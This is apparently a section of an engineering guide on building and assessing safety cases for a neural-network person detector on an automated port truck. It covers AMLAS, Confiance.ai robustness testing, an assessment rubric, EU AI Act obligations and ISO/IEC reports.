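| Newly reported attack | That attack, strengthened until scores stop falling | Closed-loop runs if the network fails |

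## Recording the choice as safety evidence

If the port's team chooses network E, an assessor who took no part in the work has to judge that choice, usually without time to repeat the tests. The team's record of the choice becomes part of the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "network E misses at most 5% of people in fog". Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result, and the argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. If E beats five other networks in a comparison, the result supports the claim that E is the best of the six, but it doesn't show that E is safe enough,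 because all six could be inadequate. The team therefore has to argue both that E meets the requirement and that there was a good reason to prefer it.

### What the assessor needs

The assessor needs five things from the team:

- All the candidates, including the seventh network, which the team rejected on paper because it needed side cameras. The number of training runs matters too, because the best score among many networks is more inflated than the best among a few.
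- The requirement, the calculation that leads back to the hazard, and the date on which the team fixed the limit. Without the date, the assessor can't tell whether the limit came before the results.
- The measurements as counts, with the time and place of each encounter. From "28 misses in 1,000 encounters", an assessor can recalculate the confidence limit. From "97.2%", nobody can.
- The reason for the choice, and what would have reversed it. Network G had the lower expected harm if fog was rare and all misses were equally harmful, and the team should record why it chose E anyway.
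- The conditions that reopen the choice.

### The argument for network E

Suppose E has also passed its final test on fresh scenes. It missed 72 people in 5,000 clear encounters and 28 in 1,000 foggy ones. The argument might then look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The 95% limit in fog is strict enough | Calculation from the safety objective, the truck's confirmation rule and weather records | The trucks stop when visibility drops below 100 metres |
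| E meets the limit in fog | 28 misses in 1,000 encounters, so a miss rate of at most 3.8% with 95% confidence | The encounters are independent and resemble the port's usual fog |
| E meets the 98% limit in clear weather | 72 misses in 5,000 encounters, so a miss rate of at most 1.75% with 95% confidence | The people in the test dress and move like those who work at the port |
| E responds within 200 milliseconds | Timings on the truck's computer under full load | No later software takes computing time away from E |
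| The team had good reason to prefer E | Results for all six networks, in which E had the largest safety margin of those that passed | More caution in fog is worth a few more misses in clear weather |
| The truck stops for people when it uses E | Closed-loop tests with dummies | The tracking software and braking threshold stay as tested |

The assessor's main job is to attack the last column. For instance, the 1,000 foggy encounters may come from only 20 mornings, with 50 encounters on each. Fog on a single morning is much the same throughout, so the results are correlated. If m is the number of encounters per morning and ρ the correlation between results from the same morning, the test is worth only as much as this number of independent encounters:

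n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

With ρ = 0.05, the effective sample size is 1,000 / 3.45, or 290. The upper limit on the 2.8% miss rate then rises from 3.8% to about 5%, which leaves E no margin. The assessor needs the date of each encounter because even a weak correlation can affect whether the network passes.

For each assumption, the record should also name an event that would require the team to reconsider the choice, such as a new tracker, a different work jacket, or a decision to let the trucks drive in thicker fog. Lee and colleagues point out that suppliers update some AI models outside the control of the system's owner. The team can detect such a change by recording a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the contents of the network's file. If the file on the truck gives a different hash, the truck is running a network that the team hasn't tested.

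### Model learning and verification in AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for building such an argument. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain it in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, using the example of a network that detects stop signs for a self-driving car. The method has six stages: scope, requirements, data, model learning, model verification and deployment. Each stage has a pattern, which is a diagram of claims with blanks that the team fills in with its own evidence.

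In the example, the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it. It must report signs that aren't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and locate real signs to within 1.2 metres. The team turns these three requirements into one for the network, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This metric combines missed signs, false detections and location errors. The network must reach 0.90 across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage. These form 1,728 combinations, and the team needs data for every combination that can occur.

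Because this score is a weighted sum, a good result on one count, such as location, can make up for missed signs. To justify the threshold, the team has to show that a network that reaches it also meets the three original requirements. An assessor should read that justification before the score.

During model learning in AMLAS, the team trains many candidates and logs its decisions about architecture, training method and settings, with the reasons. It tests the candidates on data set aside for this purpose. Here too, the team first rules out candidates that fail the safety requirements. From the rest, it picks one on the Pareto front between missed signs and false detections, and logs the reason.

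The pattern for this stage includes claims that the type of model, its parameters and the development process were all appropriate. The only evidence it lists for these three claims is the development log, which the developers write themselves. An assessor should therefore check that each entry was written when the decision was made. The reasons given can also be weak. In the example, the team picks YOLO, a well-known detector, because others have used it successfully for driving. That is a good reason to shortlist YOLO, but it is little evidence of how well YOLO will perform in the fog this car will drive in.

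Verification uses data that the developers haven't seen. These data should over-represent difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. The team therefore has to weight the results by how often each condition occurs in use before it quotes a failure rate. It also has to argue that the test computer represents the one in the vehicle and, if it uses proofs, that the mathematical model matches the real network.

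A network that fails verification can send the team back to an earlier stage, for instance to collect more data. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) keeps this loop when it extends AMLAS to networks that learn by trial and error. The loop is sensible, but each pass needs new verification data. The record should show how many passes the team made and which data it used for each.

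AMLAS also uses the DeepCert method to find the fog level at which a network fails. In an illustrative plot, the stop sign detector falls below its required score at a haze level of 0.5. The team may argue that the network is robust enough if the fog never exceeds that level in normal operation. By the conversion used earlier for the port truck, a sign 80 metres away reaches a haze level of 0.5 when visibility is still about 350 metres, which is thinner fog than a reader might expect. An assessor who saw only "robust up to 0.5" could easily approve the detector for fog in which it fails.

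### The Confiance.ai process

Confiance.ai, a French research programme, offers a more detailed procedure for the robustness test itself. Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, describe the version based on sampling and perturbation. It starts from a requirement that states how far the network's behaviour may deviate at a given strength of perturbation. An engineer then works through these steps:

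1. Collect the inputs to the test, such as the type of task, the type of data and the perturbation.
2. Choose a suitable tool from the programme's set.
3. Use the tool to perturb the test data, run the network and measure its performance.
4. Compare the result with the network's performance on the original data.
5. Report success if the difference is within the permitted deviation. If it is slightly too large, reduce the perturbation until it fits. If it is far too large, stop and report that.

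The programme's tools cover adversarial attacks, images and time series. One of them links each perturbation to a physical cause, for example blur to camera vibration and missing columns of pixels to sensor failure. This helps an assessor trace a test back to a hazard.

Reducing the perturbation until the network passes is a good way to find its limit, but it doesn't satisfy the original requirement. If the port's network passes only at 130 metres' visibility, the team must record that it failed the test at 100 metres. Measuring deviation from normal performance favours networks that perform worse to begin with. With a permitted drop of 2 percentage points, network G would fail in fog although it meets the truck's requirement, while a network that drops from 90% to 89% would pass. The team should therefore add an absolute limit.

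Companies have tried the process on weld inspection, demand forecasting and visual inspection in factories. The results are confidential, so there is no public evidence on whether it led to better choices.

### Grading how widely a team looked

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* gives outside assessors a rubric with four grades. One row covers the comparison of models:

| Grade | Evidence of comparison |
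|---|---|
| 1, lagging | Results for only one model |
| 2, basic | A small set of models, with no justification for the choice |
| 3, intermediate | A small set, with the choice justified by resources and deployment constraints |
| 4, industry leading | A wide variety from simple to complex, with a reasonable range of settings for each and results on all relevant measures |

The row is useful because it shows when a team claims to have chosen a network but tested only one. But testing more networks also inflates the selected network's score, so a team that earns the top grade by testing 100 networks needs a fresh test set even more than a team that tested five.

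Another row partly corrects for this. To earn the row's top grade, the team must record confidence intervals, variability and statistical significance, and the model must still meet its goals once the assessor takes these into account. This is close to the rule of comparing a confidence limit with the requirement. An assessor of a safety-critical system should treat this row as a pass/fail condition and the breadth of the search as supporting information.

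The evidence for the rubric is still limited. Its developers interviewed six experts and tried it on two tools that don't resemble the software in a truck that has to stop for people. One tags business documents, and the other helps allocate housing assistance.

### What law and standards require

A safety case should distinguish between law, published standards and drafts, because only law is binding in itself. In the European Union, the main general law is the AI Act. Its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The article sets no numerical level and leaves measurement to benchmarks and methods whose development the European Commission is to encourage.

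In the copy published by DATUREX, a data protection firm, Article 15(5) also requires providers to include measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. This wording doesn't specify whether a port truck needs adversarial training, so the team has to justify its answer from the hazard analysis.

As of December 2026, these duties are law but do not yet apply. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as safety components in road traffic management, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties, partly because the supporting standards were late.

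Those standards matter because a system that conforms to a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially listed for this purpose, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, last updated on 21 October 2026, only one such standard had appeared, for quality management, and the rest were still in development. A supplier who claims conformity with a harmonised standard for robustness is therefore probably citing a draft.

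Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply to many safety-critical products. An automated truck that never leaves the port, for example, probably counts as machinery. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which also includes road vehicles and civil aviation, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. Under the Omnibus, only a few articles of the AI Act apply to Section B products, and Article 15 is not one of them. The truck's binding requirements will therefore come from machinery law. Article 15 remains relevant for Section A products such as lifts.

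The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of "safety component". An AI system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A person detector that triggers the brakes clearly qualifies. A network sold only to make driving smoother may not, so the assessor should check that the truck doesn't rely on it for more than its stated purpose.

Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* turns that article of the EU AI Act into a checklist. One yes-or-no item is whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests, but even a very weak test could satisfy it. The more useful items require judgement, such as whether the tests cover all relevant scenarios and whether the accuracy thresholds suit the intended use.

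*Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, 2021) is the international document that deals most directly with the subject. As a technical report, it provides background rather than requirements. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", which nobody could test. Its workflow is more practical: the team states its goals, plans the tests, runs them, analyses the outcome, interprets it and decides whether the network has met the goals. The report sets no numerical level of robustness because goals and measures depend on the case.

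If the network misses its goals, the workflow lets the team change the goals or the measures. This is reasonable when a goal was wrong, but a team could also weaken the goals until its preferred network passes. ISO/IEC describes a test protocol that states the purpose, design and planned analysis of the tests. It offers some protection against this if the team keeps every version.

| Document | Kind | Status | Numerical level for robustness |
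|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15 of the AI Act | Law | Adopted, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | None |
| Harmonised standard on robustness | Standard that supports the law | In development as of October 2026 | None to cite yet |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Technical report | Published in 2021 | None |

ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish without the full consensus required for an International Standard. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes concept papers on machine learning as guidance. A joint group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE writes industry standards, which become a recognised route to certification once an aviation authority accepts them. A team that cites any of these documents should give the edition, its status and the relevant clause.

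A general standard could hardly set one robustness figure for every system, because the acceptable miss rate depends on the hazard and on the system around the network. If a supplier writes that a network "meets the standard for robustness", the assessor should ask which limit the supplier used and who derived it.

### The 2023 argument against neural networks

Some engineers would object that a neural network has no place in such a system at all. In 2023, Bacciu, Carta and colleagues, in *Safety and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, argued that standards advised against deep networks in safety-critical uses. They relied on a draft of ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI. The draft sorts AI technology into three classes:

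- Class I: existing functional-safety methods are sufficient.
- Class II: existing methods are not sufficient, but additional ones can reduce the risk enough.
- Class III: no known methods can provide the required safety properties.

Bacciu and colleagues placed deep networks in Class III. They thought such networks could be used only at what the draft calls Usage Level C, where the AI is not part of a safety function but can affect safety indirectly. In their example, a network estimates a passenger's stress and adjusts the driving style. If the network wrongly allows a sporty style, it puts more demand on the car's safety system but doesn't replace that system. They also proposed measuring the network's robustness, restricting its actions and providing a fallback.

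By this reasoning, network E has the wrong role, because the truck relies on it to stop for people. The port could move E to something like Level C by giving the safety function to a laser scanner that stops the truck on its own. E would then only slow the truck early, and the scanner would have to stop the truck each time E missed a person. The design is sound wherever the scanner works, but the team would have to show that the scanner works in fog.

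Even in 2023, "standards advise against it" overstated the advice. The advice came from a draft, and the final document, which ISO and IEC published in 2024, is a technical report rather than a set of requirements. The classes also depend on which methods are available, and these have improved. Verifiers can now prove properties of small control networks over their whole operating range, which makes Class II plausible for the truck's braking network. AMLAS offers a way to argue the safety case for larger networks, and the AI Act regulates high-risk AI but does not ban neural networks from it. The 2023 paper's central concern still holds for a large person detector, however. No proof covers the detector's behaviour in real fog, so its safety case rests on tests, and an independent way to stop the truck remains valuable.

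### A record to reject

An assessor may well receive a record like this: "Network K was selected for its superior robustness (score 94.1%). It complies with ISO/IEC 24029." The record gives one score, probably from one training run, and doesn't state the perturbation. The 94.1% could therefore be accuracy in light fog, the share of correct answers that stay correct under weak noise, or the result of a ten-step attack. The record also omits the number of tests, the requirement and any competing network, and the report it cites sets no robustness level to comply with.

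The single training run is acceptable if the supplier doesn't plan to retrain the network, but the other gaps are not acceptable in either case. The assessor should send the record back even if the score is 99.9%, and ask for the missing information before asking for a better network.

Longer records can be just as weak. An assessor should also reject one in which:

- the requirement has a later date than the results
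- the final score comes from the same scenes that the team used to pick the winner
- the team left out the networks it rejected
- the tests used a different version of the network from the one on the truck
- a certificate covers changes of 0.008 per pixel, but the hazard is fog.
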